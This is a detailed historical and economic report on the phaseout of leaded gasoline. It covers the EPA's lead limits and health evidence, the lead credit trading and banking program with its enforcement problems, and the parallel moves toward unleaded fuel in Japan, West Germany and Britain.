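The 1982 limit was stricter than the earlier pooled limit only once leaded gasoline fell below about 45 percent of a refinery's output. Its main effect was to make total lead use depend on how much leaded gasoline people bought. Replacing an old car with a converter car now reduced lead use, unless the owner put leaded gasoline in the new car. Under the pooled limit it might not have, because the refinery could add the unused lead to other drivers' gasoline.

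The EPA also ended most of the special treatment of small refiners. According to the notes to *Getting the Lead Out of American Gasoline*, small refiners could use 1.90 grams of lead per leaded gallon during a six-month transition, and refineries that had opened after October 1, 1976, no longer counted as small. Small refiners sued but gained only a little more time.

### Blood lead and gasoline lead, 1976 to 1980

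By 1982 the EPA had much better health evidence than it had presented in court in the 1970s. The most important came from the Second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES II), in which the government examined a large, representative sample of Americans between 1976 and 1980, measuring the lead in their blood and recording other details of their health, diet and circumstances. Researchers then compared these results with the amount of lead used in gasoline during those years.

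Schwartz and colleagues plotted average blood lead together with gasoline lead in their 1985 analysis for the EPA. Blood lead fell over the survey period as gasoline lead fell, and within each year it was higher in summer, when people drove more. The relationship persisted after the researchers used multiple regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to account for income, social position, nutrition and other sources of lead. They concluded that gasoline had supplied about half of the lead in the average American's blood during the 1970s and was responsible for about half of the cases in which children had more than 30 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood. Until 1985, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, recommended further tests and possible treatment at that level.

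This correlation does not prove that gasoline caused the change, because lead from other sources, such as the solder in food cans, might also have declined in the late 1970s. But a steady decline in food lead would not explain why blood lead rose every summer. Children play outdoors more in summer and pick up more dust, including dust from old paint, but that would not explain why blood lead fell from one year to the next. An explanation without gasoline would need at least two other causes that happened to rise and fall with the use of lead in gasoline.

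The average could also have fallen because the examiners reached places with less lead later in the survey. Schwartz and colleagues examined this possibility, and they also had records from screening programs that stayed in one place. Data from Chicago and New York showed blood lead and gasoline lead moving together there too. The children in such programs are not a representative sample of the country, but travel between survey sites cannot explain their results. In a separate study of Chicago children, a researcher named Hsia attributed 55 percent of the lead in their blood to gasoline and about 25 percent to paint. The D.C. Circuit cited this study in 1983 when it reviewed the new limits.

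The best answer to the doubts came from experiments that did not depend on trends. Lead has several isotopes, which are forms of the atom that differ slightly in weight. Researchers changed the mix of isotopes in gasoline lead so that they could recognize it in people's blood. Their estimates of gasoline's contribution were similar to the survey's, so the evidence that gasoline lead reached the blood in large amounts was strong. The figure of one half is less certain because it is an average and depends on how well the researchers separated gasoline's contribution from other factors.

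The converter probably helped produce this evidence, because for most of the survey gasoline lead was falling as a result of new cars needing unleaded fuel. The EPA's health limits did not take effect until October 1979, near the end of the survey. Without that earlier decline, researchers would have had only seasonal changes and differences between places to study, much as in 1973.

### What the EPA counted in 1985

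In August 1984 the EPA proposed cutting the limit from 1.10 to 0.10 grams per leaded gallon. Schwartz and colleagues estimated the costs and benefits of the final rule for each year to 1992. Their figures for 1986, the first year at 0.10 grams, are in millions of 1983 dollars and assume that the rule would end 80 percent of misfueling:

| Item | 1986 |
|---|---|
| Children's health | 600 |
| Adult blood pressure | 5,897 |
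| Conventional pollutants | 222 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Fuel economy | 187 |
| Total benefits | 7,821 |
| Refining costs | 608 |
| Net benefits | 7,213 |
| Net benefits without blood pressure | 1,316 |

The researchers estimated the costs using a computer model of American refineries that calculated the cheapest way to meet demand for gasoline and other products. They ran it with a limit of 1.10 grams of lead per gallon and again with 0.10 grams, and took the difference as the cost of the rule. Real refineries are less flexible than the model, which would make both results too low but should have had little effect on the difference between them. Refiners could not build much new equipment by 1986, so the researchers also tested whether existing plants could meet demand. Supply fell short only when they combined several very unlikely problems, and then only in the summer months.

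The $600 million estimate for children included only medical care and extra schooling. In 1985 the CDC had lowered its blood lead threshold for follow-up from 30 to 25 micrograms per deciliter. Schwartz and colleagues calculated that the rule would keep 172,000 children below the new threshold in 1986 if misfueling ended completely. They valued each case at $3,500, with $900 for medical care and $2,600 for extra schooling. The schooling figure is an average across all these children, only about a fifth of whom were assumed to need it. They counted nothing for lasting damage that treatment and schooling could not reverse. They also predicted that 1.7 million fewer children would have more than 15 micrograms per deciliter, but gave no value to reductions among children who would have been below 25 anyway. The estimate is therefore probably too low.

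Lower blood pressure accounted for three quarters of the total benefits. Two new studies, by Pirkle and colleagues and by Harlan and colleagues, had used NHANES II to link lead with higher blood pressure in men. From this, Schwartz and colleagues predicted that the rule would prevent 1.8 million cases of high blood pressure among men aged 40 to 59 in 1986. They predicted that it would also prevent 5,350 heart attacks, 1,115 strokes and 5,160 deaths among white men of that age. They valued each prevented death at $1 million, so prevented deaths accounted for most of the $5.9 billion in blood pressure benefits. EPA guidelines allowed values from $400,000 to $7 million. The studies were so new that other scientists had had little time to examine them, and the EPA did not rely on them when it set the limits.

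The $222 million benefit from reducing conventional pollutants (hydrocarbons, nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide) depended on converters, because less misfueling would leave more of them working. Schwartz and colleagues valued the drop in emissions in two ways and took the average. In one, they estimated the harm the pollution would have done, almost all of it from ozone. In the other, they valued each ton of pollution avoided at what it had cost to prevent a ton with the equipment that misfueling destroyed. They counted no benefit for the second half of 1985, when they expected misfueling to continue unchanged.

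Converter protection was a small part of the economic case. Without its $222 million, and still excluding blood-pressure benefits, the rule would have had net benefits of $1,094 million in 1986. A reader who doubted both the blood-pressure studies and the savings on maintenance and fuel would have needed the converter benefits to reach a positive result, because the children's health benefits alone were $8 million less than the refining costs. Schwartz and colleagues also tested other limits and assumptions about misfueling. In every case, with or without blood-pressure benefits, the strictest limit they considered had the highest net benefits.

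### The last cuts and the ban

The EPA announced the new limits on March 4, 1985. Refiners' comments and further runs of the model had persuaded the agency that the industry could start earlier than proposed, so it added an intermediate limit of 0.50 grams per leaded gallon, effective July 1, 1985. The limit fell to 0.10 grams on January 1, 1986. The average gallon of gasoline in 1973 contained 20 to 30 times as much lead as the 1986 limit allowed in a leaded gallon.

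The EPA still allowed 0.10 grams of lead per gallon as a safety margin because unleaded gasoline might damage some older engines. Many cars built before 1971, and some trucks and farm machines, had valve seats (the rings that valves close against) made of softer metal, which lead in the fuel protected from wear. In laboratory and track tests with unleaded gasoline, these seats sometimes wore out early when the engines ran for a long time at high speed under heavy load.

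Experience on the road was more reassuring. In the mid-1970s the US Army switched many kinds of vehicles and engines, including heavy trucks and generators, to unleaded gasoline and detected no increase in valve-seat problems. The Postal Service switched its heavy trucks in 1980, and its maintenance records showed no unusual wear. This evidence gave the EPA another reason to consider a ban. Its analysts estimated that going from 0.10 grams to zero in 1988 would cost refiners an extra $149 million and bring extra benefits of $193 million to $635 million. Newell and Rogers report that the agency still decided to wait rather than risk damage to older engines.

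In 1990, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban leaded gasoline in all motor vehicles after December 31, 1995, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1995). The EPA announced the final step of the phaseout on January 29, 1996, by which time refiners had removed virtually all the lead.

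## How refiners traded and banked lead credits

In 1982, the EPA set a limit of 1.1 grams of lead per leaded gallon and let refineries trade lead credits. A refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell the unused grams as credits to a refinery that wanted to use more. Trading began in November 1982, and in 1985 the EPA added banking, which let refiners save credits for later. A table in *The Origins and Practice of Emissions Trading* (Gorman and Solomon, 2002) lists the program as starting in 1979, but the text explains that the EPA at that time allowed only averaging over three months within a single refinery.

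### Why the 1981 review ended in tighter limits

In August 1981 the White House announced a review of the lead limits. Ronald Reagan's administration had promised to reduce regulation, and Loeb writes in *Leading the Charge* that all sides expected the review to weaken the limits. Most refiners supported repeal at first. Small refiners had the most to gain because they usually lacked the equipment to replace the octane that lead supplied.

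Small refiners also lost another form of protection in 1981, when the administration ended federal price and allocation controls. Those controls had favored small refineries after the 1973 oil embargo, and the number of American refineries had grown from 268 in 1973 to 324 in 1981. Newell and Rogers report that the number fell back to its pre-embargo level within two years of the controls ending. The lead limits therefore cannot have caused all of the closures.

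Several large refiners changed sides during the review. They had spent years preparing to make unleaded gasoline for cars with catalytic converters. Cities Service, for example, announced in 1971 that it would build a reformer at Lake Charles, Louisiana, to process 30,000 barrels a day, three years before large filling stations had to sell unleaded gasoline. By the early 1980s, several large companies could get below the lead limits at lower cost than small refiners. If the government repealed the limits, competitors that had not invested in such equipment could keep using cheap lead. The large companies decided they would do better if the limits stayed and small refiners lost their exemptions.

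The converter therefore contributed indirectly to the health limits, because large refiners had built equipment to make unleaded gasoline and so had a commercial reason to support strict rules for everyone. Loeb also credits public opinion, which firmly opposed weakening the limits. In 1982 the CDC released new evidence of harm from lead, and the administration needed an alternative to repeal.

EPA analysts had suggested trading earlier but found little support. Now large refiners could sell credits they did not need, small refiners could buy credits instead of equipment, and the administration could describe the result as a market-based policy. Gorman and Solomon point out that extending the exemptions instead would have rewarded small refiners for failing to invest. Loeb notes that supporters of emissions trading had promoted it as a way to relax regulation, but here it helped to justify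 stricter rules.

The small refiners sued over the compromise. The EPA had issued the rule on October 29, 1982, and expected them to meet an interim limit of 1.90 grams from November 1. In January 1983 the D.C. Circuit struck down the interim limit because the agency had not given adequate notice. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), the judges also found little evidence that an untested credit market would develop quickly enough to help.

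That doubt was reasonable because, until July 1983, small refineries could trade only with each other. Few of them could easily replace lead, so few would have credits to sell. A later ruling, summarized in the Environmental Law Reporter (1983), rejected the challenge to the permanent limit. The court held that the EPA could regulate lead in fuel more strictly than the national air quality standard for lead required.

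### How two refineries could share one limit

The EPA called the system inter-refinery averaging and left refiners to arrange the trades. They did not need its approval beforehand. After each quarter, a refinery reported how much leaded gasoline it had made, how much lead it had used, and how many credits it had traded and with whom. It complied if:

(lead used + credits sold − credits bought) ÷ leaded gallons ≤ the limit

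A refinery had to count the credits it sold as lead it had used, so it could not sell the credit for a gram of lead and also add that gram to its gasoline. The table shows a trade under the 1.1-gram limit.

| | Refinery A | Refinery B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline made | 100 million gallons | 50 million gallons |
| Actual lead per gallon | 0.8 g | 1.7 g |
| Lead used | 80 million g | 85 million g |
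| Credits traded | sells 30 million | buys 30 million |
| Lead counted toward the limit | 110 million g | 55 million g |
| Counted lead per gallon | 1.1 g | 1.1 g |

Together the refineries used 165 million grams of lead in 150 million gallons, an average of 1.1 grams per gallon. The trade changed where refiners used the lead but did not raise the average.

Newell and Rogers give the opposite signs, subtracting the lead that a refinery "allocated (sold)" to others and adding the lead it bought. With those signs, refinery A's average would be 0.5 grams and refinery B's would be 2.3, so a refinery over the limit could comply by selling credits it did not have. The formula probably refers to lead use rather than credits. Refinery B would assign 30 million grams of its own use to refinery A on paper and subtract that amount from its total. If so, the formula is correct, but the words "sold" and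 "bought" are swapped.

Kerr and Maré (1998), in *Transaction Costs and Tradable Permit Markets*, express the rule as l + Q = 1.1g, where l is the lead a refinery uses, Q is the credits it sells minus those it buys, and g is its leaded gallons. They assume that each refinery maximizes its profit, so it should replace lead with other sources of octane until replacing one more gram would cost as much as a credit. Up to that point, the refinery gains by replacing lead and selling the credits, after which buying a credit costs less than replacing another gram.

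Suppose refinery A can replace lead for 0.4 cents a gram, refinery B would have to spend 1.5 cents, and a one-gram credit costs 1 cent. If A sells B 30 million credits, A gains $180,000 and B saves $150,000.

The equation also shows a weakness in the rule. A refinery received another 1.1 credits for each additional gallon of leaded gasoline it made. At 1 cent a credit, this subsidized leaded gasoline by 1.1 cents a gallon while the government wanted people to use less of it. Kerr and Maré consider this poor design, but they could not see the effect in national figures because leaded production kept falling as cars with converters replaced older ones.

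### Saving credits for the 0.10-gram limit

In 1983 and 1984, credits expired at the end of the quarter in which a refinery earned them, so a refinery with more credits than it could use or sell had no reason to cut its lead further. This became a bigger problem when the EPA decided to lower the limit to 0.50 grams in July 1985 and 0.10 grams in January 1986. Many refiners needed new equipment to meet the 0.10-gram limit, and they could not all install it at once.

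On April 2, 1985, the EPA issued a rule that let refiners bank lead credits. GAO's *Vehicle Emissions* (1986) explains that refiners could earn credits in any quarter of 1985, including the one that had just ended, and use or sell them from April 1, 1985, to December 31, 1987. Cutting lead below 0.10 grams per gallon earned no additional credits. GAO found that the EPA's authority over fuels under the Clean Air Act allowed it to permit banking.

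A hypothetical refinery makes 10 million gallons of leaded gasoline every quarter. In the first half of 1985 it uses 0.7 grams of lead per gallon instead of the 1.1 grams allowed, and banks 4 million credits each quarter. From January 1986 the limit allows it only 1 million grams a quarter, but it can also draw on its 8 million banked credits. Using 4 million in each of the next two quarters would let it make gasoline with 0.5 grams per gallon while it finishes installing equipment. Using 1 million in each of the eight quarters to the end of 1987 would let it make gasoline with 0.2 grams per gallon.

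Refiners began saving credits immediately. They deposited 3.4 billion in the first quarter of 1985, 5 billion in the second and 1.1 billion in the third, according to EPA data that GAO published. Deposits fell in the third quarter because a stricter limit took effect on July 1. A gallon with 0.10 grams of lead earned a full credit before that date but only 0.4 of a credit afterwards. Newell and Rogers put the year's total at 10.6 billion grams, or 10,600 metric tons of lead.

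California refiners had less opportunity to bank credits. The state already limited lead to 0.8 grams per gallon, and the EPA did not let refiners bank credits earned just by obeying a stricter state rule. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Union Oil Co. of Cal. v. EPA* describes a court challenge to this restriction. Without the restriction, California refiners would have earned 0.3 credits per gallon for a reduction they had to make anyway.

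The EPA said that banking would not increase the total amount of lead refiners could use from 1985 to 1987. Banking did shift some of that use to later years, so people breathed less lead in 1985 and more in 1986 and 1987. In the first quarter of 1986, leaded gasoline still averaged more than 0.2 grams of lead per gallon, over twice the new limit. Members of Congress who worried that too little lead would damage valves in older farm engines had passed a law requiring the EPA to report to Congress if the average fell below 0.2 grams.

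According to GAO's description of the 1985 regulation, refineries could not earn credits after December 31, 1985, but they could buy and sell banked credits until December 31, 1987. From January 1, 1988, each refinery had to meet the 0.10-gram limit by itself. Accounts disagree about when trading ended, mostly because they do not separate new credits from banked ones. Newell and Rogers give several dates, and one of them, the end of 1986, matches neither deadline.

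The EPA stopped letting refiners create new credits so that they would have no reason to go below 0.10 grams of lead per gallon, the level the agency had kept to protect older engines.

### How much refiners traded

Traded credits equaled about 7 percent of the lead used in the third quarter of 1983 and more than 50 percent in the second quarter of 1987. Newell and Rogers took these figures from a 1989 study by the economists Robert Hahn and Gordon Hester, and see them as evidence of an increasingly active market. But part of the rise came from a drop in total lead use. The 1987 limit was one-eleventh of the 1983 limit, and leaded sales had fallen, so even a modest number of trades would have been a large share of the remaining lead.

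Other measures also suggest refiners used the system widely. Kerr and Maré count 300 to 400 potential traders in 1983 and 1984, and 167 to 345 trades each quarter. Gorman and Solomon report that more than half of all refineries took part in 1985, when refiners traded 15 percent of the credits and banked 35 percent.

Many of these trades took place within a single company. Kerr and Maré obtained records from 30 major oil companies with 87 refineries. These refineries made 67 percent of their credit purchases and 70 percent of their credit sales within their own company. A manager at one large company said it did 95 percent of its trading internally because credit prices were so sensitive. Internal trading probably made up a smaller share across the whole industry, because small companies with one refinery could trade only with outsiders. Still, much of the new market consisted of large companies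 averaging across their own plants, which the EPA had refused to allow in 1973.

When companies traded credits with each other, small refiners tended to buy them from large ones. The small refiners were still better off than under a uniform limit without trading, because any refinery that found credits too expensive could cut its lead instead.

### What trading saved

The EPA did not collect comprehensive data on credit prices, so every figure for the savings is an estimate. Newell and Rogers cite anecdotal reports that credits usually cost less than 1 cent before banking began and between 2 and 5 cents afterwards. One would expect this rise because each additional gram of lead costs more to replace than the last, and refiners could use a banked credit to avoid replacing a gram in 1986, when they had already made the cheap reductions. Hahn and Hester used these prices to estimate that the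 system saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

Before the program began, the EPA estimated the savings from banking alone, using the refinery model with which it assessed the 1985 limits. It predicted that refiners would bank 7 billion to 9.1 billion grams and save $173 million to $226 million, or about 16 to 20 percent of the cost of the 0.10-gram limit. Newell and Rogers argue that the real saving was probably larger because refiners banked 10.6 billion grams. The top prediction equals about 2.5 cents a gram, which is within the range of reported prices. At that rate, banking would have saved roughly $260 million. But the rate is a prediction, and nobody measured what refiners actually saved. The EPA made no comparable prediction for trading.

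Kerr and Maré studied the market without price data by looking at which refineries traded in each quarter of 1983 and 1984, and how much. They used each refinery's characteristics to estimate how much it stood to gain by trading. If a refinery with a lot to gain stayed out of the market, the cost of making a trade was a likely reason. They left out 1985 and later years, when refiners might have bought credits in the hope that prices would rise.

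They estimated that these costs reduced the potential gains by 10 to 20 percent, by preventing some trades and adding expense to the rest. Newell and Rogers, citing an earlier version of the study, put the loss at about 10 percent.

The small refiners whom the EPA had most wanted to help had the most trouble trading credits. Refineries were more likely to stay out of the market if they were small, belonged to a small company or were their company's only refinery. A large company could use a computer model of the national refining industry to estimate what credits should cost, and its staff already knew potential trading partners from buying and selling unfinished oil products. A small seller also had to convince buyers that its credits were genuine, because refiners traded credits before the EPA checked them. One broker told Kerr and Maré that establishing the credibility of small sellers'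 credits was among her main tasks.

### Which refineries installed new equipment

Trading could also affect which refineries invested in replacing lead. Under a uniform limit, a refinery must reduce its lead even if the equipment costs far more there than elsewhere. With trading, a refinery that can install the equipment cheaply has more reason to do so because it can sell the credits, and a refinery with high costs can buy those credits and postpone or avoid the investment.

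Newell and Kerr (2003), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, tested this with data on when American refineries installed isomerization equipment, which raises octane, from 1971 to 1995. They used a duration model, which estimates how likely a refinery is to install a technology at a given time if it has not yet done so. This let them compare periods with strict and lenient limits, and periods with and without trading, while accounting for equipment costs and each refinery's size and sophistication.

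Stricter limits led to much more investment in isomerization. Low-cost refineries were more likely to invest than high-cost ones whether or not they could trade credits, but the difference was significantly larger when they could. The theory predicts this if refiners respond to credit prices.

The result does not show that trading increased the total amount of new equipment. A uniform limit might have led to more, because every refinery would have had to comply by itself. Trading could save money because some refineries did not have to install any. The study also does not establish whether trading encouraged anyone to invent better technology.

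### Credits from alcohol

The EPA defined a refinery broadly, apparently to prevent companies from escaping the rules. The definition included anyone who increased the volume of leaded gasoline by adding another component. Alcohol contains no lead, so a business that mixed it into leaded gasoline lowered the gasoline's average lead content and earned credits.

Suppose a large filling station buys 900,000 gallons of gasoline with 1.1 grams of lead per gallon and adds 100,000 gallons of alcohol. The million-gallon mixture contains 990,000 grams of lead, or 0.99 grams per gallon. The limit of 1.1 grams per gallon allows 1.1 million grams, so the station earns 110,000 credits. It could sell them for 2 to 5 cents each, or $2,200 to $5,500 in total.

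In this example, the station has diluted the lead that a refinery put into the gasoline without removing any, and the buyer of the credits can use another 110,000 grams elsewhere. Total lead use stays the same if the alcohol replaces 100,000 gallons of leaded gasoline that drivers would otherwise have bought, but rises if the credits merely encourage the sale of more leaded fuel.

The EPA had expected reports from roughly 250 ordinary refineries, but about 300 alcohol blenders were reporting trades at the start of 1985, and about 600 were within a year. Newell and Rogers point out that blending may have been a cheap way to reduce the need for lead, and that a strength of flexible rules is that people find methods regulators have not thought of. But the EPA had to check a report from every blender, and many were full of mistakes. A fixed allowance of credits for each established refinery would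 have avoided both this problem and the subsidy for making more leaded gasoline.

### False credits and late enforcement

GAO examined 374 of the 724 reports filed for the second quarter of 1985 and found errors in 132 of them, or 35 percent. Blenders made almost half of the errors. Fifty-three of the faulty reports would have created about 5 million false credits if the EPA had not corrected them, equal to about 0.1 percent of the 5 billion credits that refiners banked that quarter.

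Deliberate fraud could involve far more lead. Employees at one refinery overstated its production of leaded gasoline for four quarters in 1983 and 1984, which let it use about 300 million grams more lead than the limit allowed. At 1.1 grams per gallon, they would have needed to invent more than 270 million gallons. The company discovered and reported the fraud. Prosecutors obtained indictments against the employees, and the government proposed a fine of about $2.6 million. The proposed fine was no larger than what the lead might have cost the company legally, since 300 million credits at just under a cent each would have cost about $3 million.

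Refiners could overstate their gasoline production more easily than they could understate their lead use. Only a few manufacturers sold lead additives, and the EPA could compare their sales with refiners' reported purchases. It had no similar check on reported gasoline production. The Department of Energy collected production figures but would not share data on individual refineries because they were confidential, and state tax records covered sales rather than production.

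GAO compared the two sets of production figures for 160 refineries. For 146 of them, the volume reported to the EPA was lower than the Energy Department's figure or no more than 10 percent above it. GAO asked 11 of the other refineries to explain the difference. Most of those that answered had a plausible explanation, such as blending that they did not have to report to the Energy Department, but three could not fully explain it. The comparison suggests that few ordinary refineries reported large amounts of gasoline they never made, but it excluded blenders and importers, about whom the EPA knew less.

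False credits were hard to recover once a refiner had sold them. In the third quarter of 1985, one refiner calculated its credits using the old limit of 1.10 grams instead of the new limit of 0.50. It repeated the mistake in the fourth quarter before the EPA noticed, and sold some of the credits. After the EPA corrected the account, the refiner was 428,000 credits short. The agency told the buyer not to use or resell the credits, but it had not decided whether to penalize the buyer, the seller or both.

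The EPA was slow to establish how many valid credits existed. The number of companies filing reports rose from about 400 in December 1984 to about 900 in June 1985. One employee checked the reports by hand, and two others entered them into a computer part-time. In the first quarter of 1985, 22 refineries claimed to have bought a total of about 70 million credits that no seller had reported, and 27 claimed to have sold about 50 million that no buyer had reported. By June 1986 the EPA had still not finished reconciling the previous year's accounts. Refiners could no longer earn credits by then, so a company that had sold false ones might have none left for the agency to deduct.

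By that date the EPA had also identified 25 possible violations of the banking rules but had acted on none of them, because it had no policy on penalties. An official told GAO that the staff had been busy with other investigations, including misfueling cases. The EPA's *Prohibition on Gasoline Containing Lead or Lead Additives for Highway Use* later attributed the phasedown partly to "aggressive enforcement", which fits the last two years of the program better than the first four.

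Enforcement grew stricter once the EPA began to audit refineries. Newell and Rogers date the audits from 1985, but GAO found that the agency did not hire a consultant to design an audit method until February 1986 and had completed four audits by that June. Through 1986 the EPA issued 71 notices of violation, mostly based on inconsistencies in refiners' reports, and proposed penalties of $17.8 million. In 1987 it issued only 17 notices but proposed more than $54 million in penalties, which raised the average per notice from about $250,000 to more than $3 million.

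The EPA had expected a few large refiners to commit most of the violations, but it found many small refiners with few credits each, which were harder to pursue. Some violators settled by giving up credits instead of paying, which let the EPA retire about 150 million credits. Newell and Rogers repeat an estimate that these were worth about $40 million, or 27 cents each. At the reported prices of 2 to 5 cents, they would have been worth only $3 million to $7.5 million.

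John Holley and Phyllis Anderson, who reviewed the program for the EPA in 1989, believed that the audits discouraged cheating, because violations fell as audits increased. The audits may well have helped, but refiners also had fewer ways to cheat after 1985. They could no longer create new credits by reporting gasoline they hadn't made, although they could still exaggerate production to make their average lead content look lower.

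## How unleaded gasoline spread from Japan and Europe to the rest of the world

American refiners could use their banked lead credits until the end of 1987. By then Japan had stopped selling leaded gasoline for cars, and West Germany was about to ban leaded regular. Both countries had started by reducing the lead in ordinary gasoline and later made a lead-free grade widely available. The United States first required large filling stations to sell unleaded gasoline, and its health-based limits on lead took effect five years later.

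### Japan cuts lead before converters are common

In the spring of 1970, Japanese news media reported unusually high levels of lead in the blood of people living near Ushigome Yanagicho, a busy crossing in Tokyo. *The History of the Elimination of Leaded Gasoline* (Umeda, 2022) says the reports came from a local health association's tests and led to public demands for a ban on tetraethyl lead (TEL). The findings may have been wrong, because Tokyo's public health bureau denied in June that tests of the residents had detected any lead contamination, according to *Responding to Emissions Controls*, part of Toyota's company history. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) nevertheless told refiners that month to reduce lead in stages.

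The effect was quick. The figures in the next table come from Honda (1971), a notice about the company's preparations for the new fuel. They are in cubic centimetres of lead additive per gallon, and each cubic centimetre contains about a gram of lead.

| | Premium | Regular |
|---|---|---|
| May 1970 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| August 1970 | 0.5–1.3 | 0.3–1.2 |
| MITI's target for April 1974 | 0 | 0 |

Octane ratings also fell, from 100 to 97.6 for premium and from 92 to 90 for regular, so refiners had not replaced all the octane that the lead had supplied. In March 1971 the cabinet lowered the legal limit on lead from 4.8 to 1.1 cubic centimetres per gallon. Regular gasoline had contained no more than that before the cuts began, so the order mostly confirmed what refiners had already done.

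Umeda found that MITI and the carmakers had moved toward technology that needed unleaded gasoline before the reports from Ushigome raised alarm over health. They did so in February 1970, a month after GM's similar announcement in the United States, because they expected American exhaust standards to become stricter and wanted Japanese cars to meet them. Some car engineers apparently considered the health argument emotional, unlike their own technical approach.

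Umeda still considers the public alarm a strong influence, and the timing supports this. A catalyst needs gasoline with almost no lead, so premium still contained too much for converters after its lead was roughly halved within three months. In February 1971, Honda was still saying that catalytic mufflers might become necessary in the future. MITI's goal of removing all the lead by 1974 made much more sense as preparation for converters. Japan therefore started cutting lead before converters were in general use, but after its government and carmakers had begun planning for cars that would need unleaded fuel.

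Because unleaded gasoline can cause valve seats to wear, Honda also worked with Sumitomo Electric to develop heat-resistant iron alloys for them. It planned to introduce the alloys across its cars and motorcycles from the spring of 1971. Honda had designed them for gasoline containing about as much lead as the EPA later allowed in unleaded, and said in a notice that completely lead-free gasoline would require further changes to some engines. The same notice announced the CVCC engine, then in development, which did not depend on unleaded gasoline.

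Japan's regular gasoline became lead-free in February 1975, ten months after MITI's target date. Unleaded premium did not go on sale until 1983, according to Cosmo Oil's *Fuel Oil Quality Regulations and Responses*, a refiner's account. Leaded production ended in 1987, once cars with vulnerable valve seats had disappeared from the market. Umeda and Our World in Data give 1986 as the final year for cars. Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* gives 1983, probably because unleaded premium arrived then. Whichever date is right, Japan was the first country to finish. According to Cosmo Oil, the Japanese oil industry invested about 300 billion yen in removing lead.

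From 1975 to 1983, Japanese drivers who wanted leaded gasoline had to buy premium, which ordinarily costs more than regular. Drivers looking for the cheapest fuel therefore had no reason to put leaded gasoline in cars that required unleaded, as many Americans did.

Japan also avoided a long dispute over how much lead people could safely breathe. In August 1976, an official advisory council concluded that the country did not need an air quality standard for lead. According to a notice published by Japan's Ministry of the Environment (1976), the council reached this conclusion because lead-free gasoline and limits on factory emissions had already reduced the pollution, and it expected no harm to health if lead in the air stayed at the current level.

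### West Germany limits lead without removing it

West Germany limited lead in gasoline more than ten years before it sold unleaded gasoline. A law of August 1971 capped lead at 0.4 grams per litre from January 1972 and 0.15 grams from January 1976. Typical German gasoline had contained about 0.6 grams, according to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

The government justified the limits mainly as a precaution. People inhaled lead from exhaust, and more of it settled on crops that people and animals ate. Hagner (1999) explains in *Historical review of European gasoline lead content regulations* that scientists had not proved this exposure was harmful. Even in 1976, a German medical study could not show that lead from traffic endangered children. The government's 1971 environmental program had also mentioned that lead would interfere with equipment for cleaning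 exhaust, but the new limits still allowed far too much lead for a catalyst.

German refiners had warned that the law would raise their costs. The first cut saved them money because they bought less lead, and it required no new investment. The second cut was expensive. Two 1975 studies estimated the investment at 650 million to 1.04 billion marks, depending on the type of refinery, and the extra cost of gasoline at about 1 to 3 pfennigs a litre. A company could get a temporary exemption by paying 1 or 2 pfennigs a litre. The government had allowed for shortages, but none occurred, partly because German refineries were running at only about 60 percent of capacity.

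The limits also created a problem for the European Community, the predecessor of the European Union, because refineries in other member countries could no longer sell their ordinary gasoline in West Germany. The European Commission, which proposes Community laws, wanted common limits, but in 1975 a committee of the European Parliament objected to a limit of 0.15 grams because it would require large investments and increase fuel consumption.

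The member states compromised in Directive 78/611 of 1978. From 1981, no member could allow more than 0.4 grams of lead per litre, but each could set a stricter limit, down to 0.15. West Germany could therefore keep its own limit, but no member could require lead-free gasoline. The table converts the European limits into the American units used in earlier sections.

| Gasoline | Grams of lead per litre | Grams of lead per US gallon |
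|---|---|---|
| Typical West German gasoline before 1972 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| West German limit from 1972, Community maximum from 1981 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| West German limit from 1976, lowest limit the Community allowed | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Unleaded gasoline, as the Community defined it in 1985 | 0.013 | 0.05 |

The limits of 1972 and 1976 cut the lead in each litre of German gasoline by three quarters. But gasoline at the 1976 limit still contained more than eleven times as much lead as the later unleaded grade.

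### Britain changes its mind about children's health

Britain moved more slowly. In 1971 the government planned to cut the lead in gasoline from 0.84 to 0.4 grams per litre by 1976, but it postponed the final step until the Community required it. Nigel Haigh, who wrote the account of European policy in Needleman and Gee's chapter, suspects the delay was connected to the lead additive industry, because Europe's largest additive plant was in Britain. Erik Millstone, who wrote the chapter's account of the British debate, also raises this possibility but says the industry's influence is difficult to establish.

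In 1980 a government committee under Professor Lawther reported that it could not reach clear conclusions about the effect of small amounts of lead on children's intelligence and behaviour, but it still advised reducing emissions. In 1981 the government decided to lower the limit to 0.15 grams by the end of 1985. The health and environment ministries had wanted to require lead-free gasoline, but the transport and energy ministries and the Treasury defeated them.

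Two years later the government reversed that decision. In the meantime a new organisation, the Campaign for Lead-Free Air (CLEAR), had publicised the evidence on children and lobbied politicians, with money from a wealthy supporter. In April 1983 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution recommended that all new cars run on lead-free gasoline. It argued that no other toxin was so widespread in people and animals at levels so close to those that cause illness. Even ordinary exposure led to levels in the body more than a tenth of those at which symptoms appeared.

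The government accepted the recommendation within half an hour of publication. Haigh attributes this speed to the campaign and to an approaching general election. He thinks CLEAR may also have prompted the Royal Commission to study lead, although the Commission's chairman, Richard Southwood, disagreed.

The British government began supporting lead-free gasoline in 1983 without conclusive proof that lead was harming children, much as the D.C. Circuit had accepted action before proof of harm when it interpreted "endanger" in 1976. The government later asked a panel of the Medical Research Council whether the evidence proved that lead was doing British children "obvious harm". Millstone argues that this standard was too high because strong but incomplete evidence could not meet it. The panel's first report, in 1984, emphasised the weaknesses of the studies. Its second, in 1988, found the evidence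 consistent with a small effect on children's performance but not conclusive, and said it would be prudent to keep reducing lead.

### German forests and the Community directive

Britain needed the Community to change its rules, because Directive 78/611 did not allow a limit below 0.15 grams. The Commission responded negatively when British officials first approached it in April 1983. The debate changed when West Germany began to want lead-free gasoline for a different reason.

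From 1981, foresters found widespread damage to German trees. Scientists connected it with acid rain and other pollution formed from nitrogen oxides. Cars produced about 55 percent of the country's nitrogen oxides in 1982. The three-way converter could remove most of these gases from exhaust, but it needed unleaded gasoline. In July 1983 the German government provisionally decided to introduce unleaded gasoline by 1986, along with exhaust limits as strict as the American ones, and it confirmed the plan in October.

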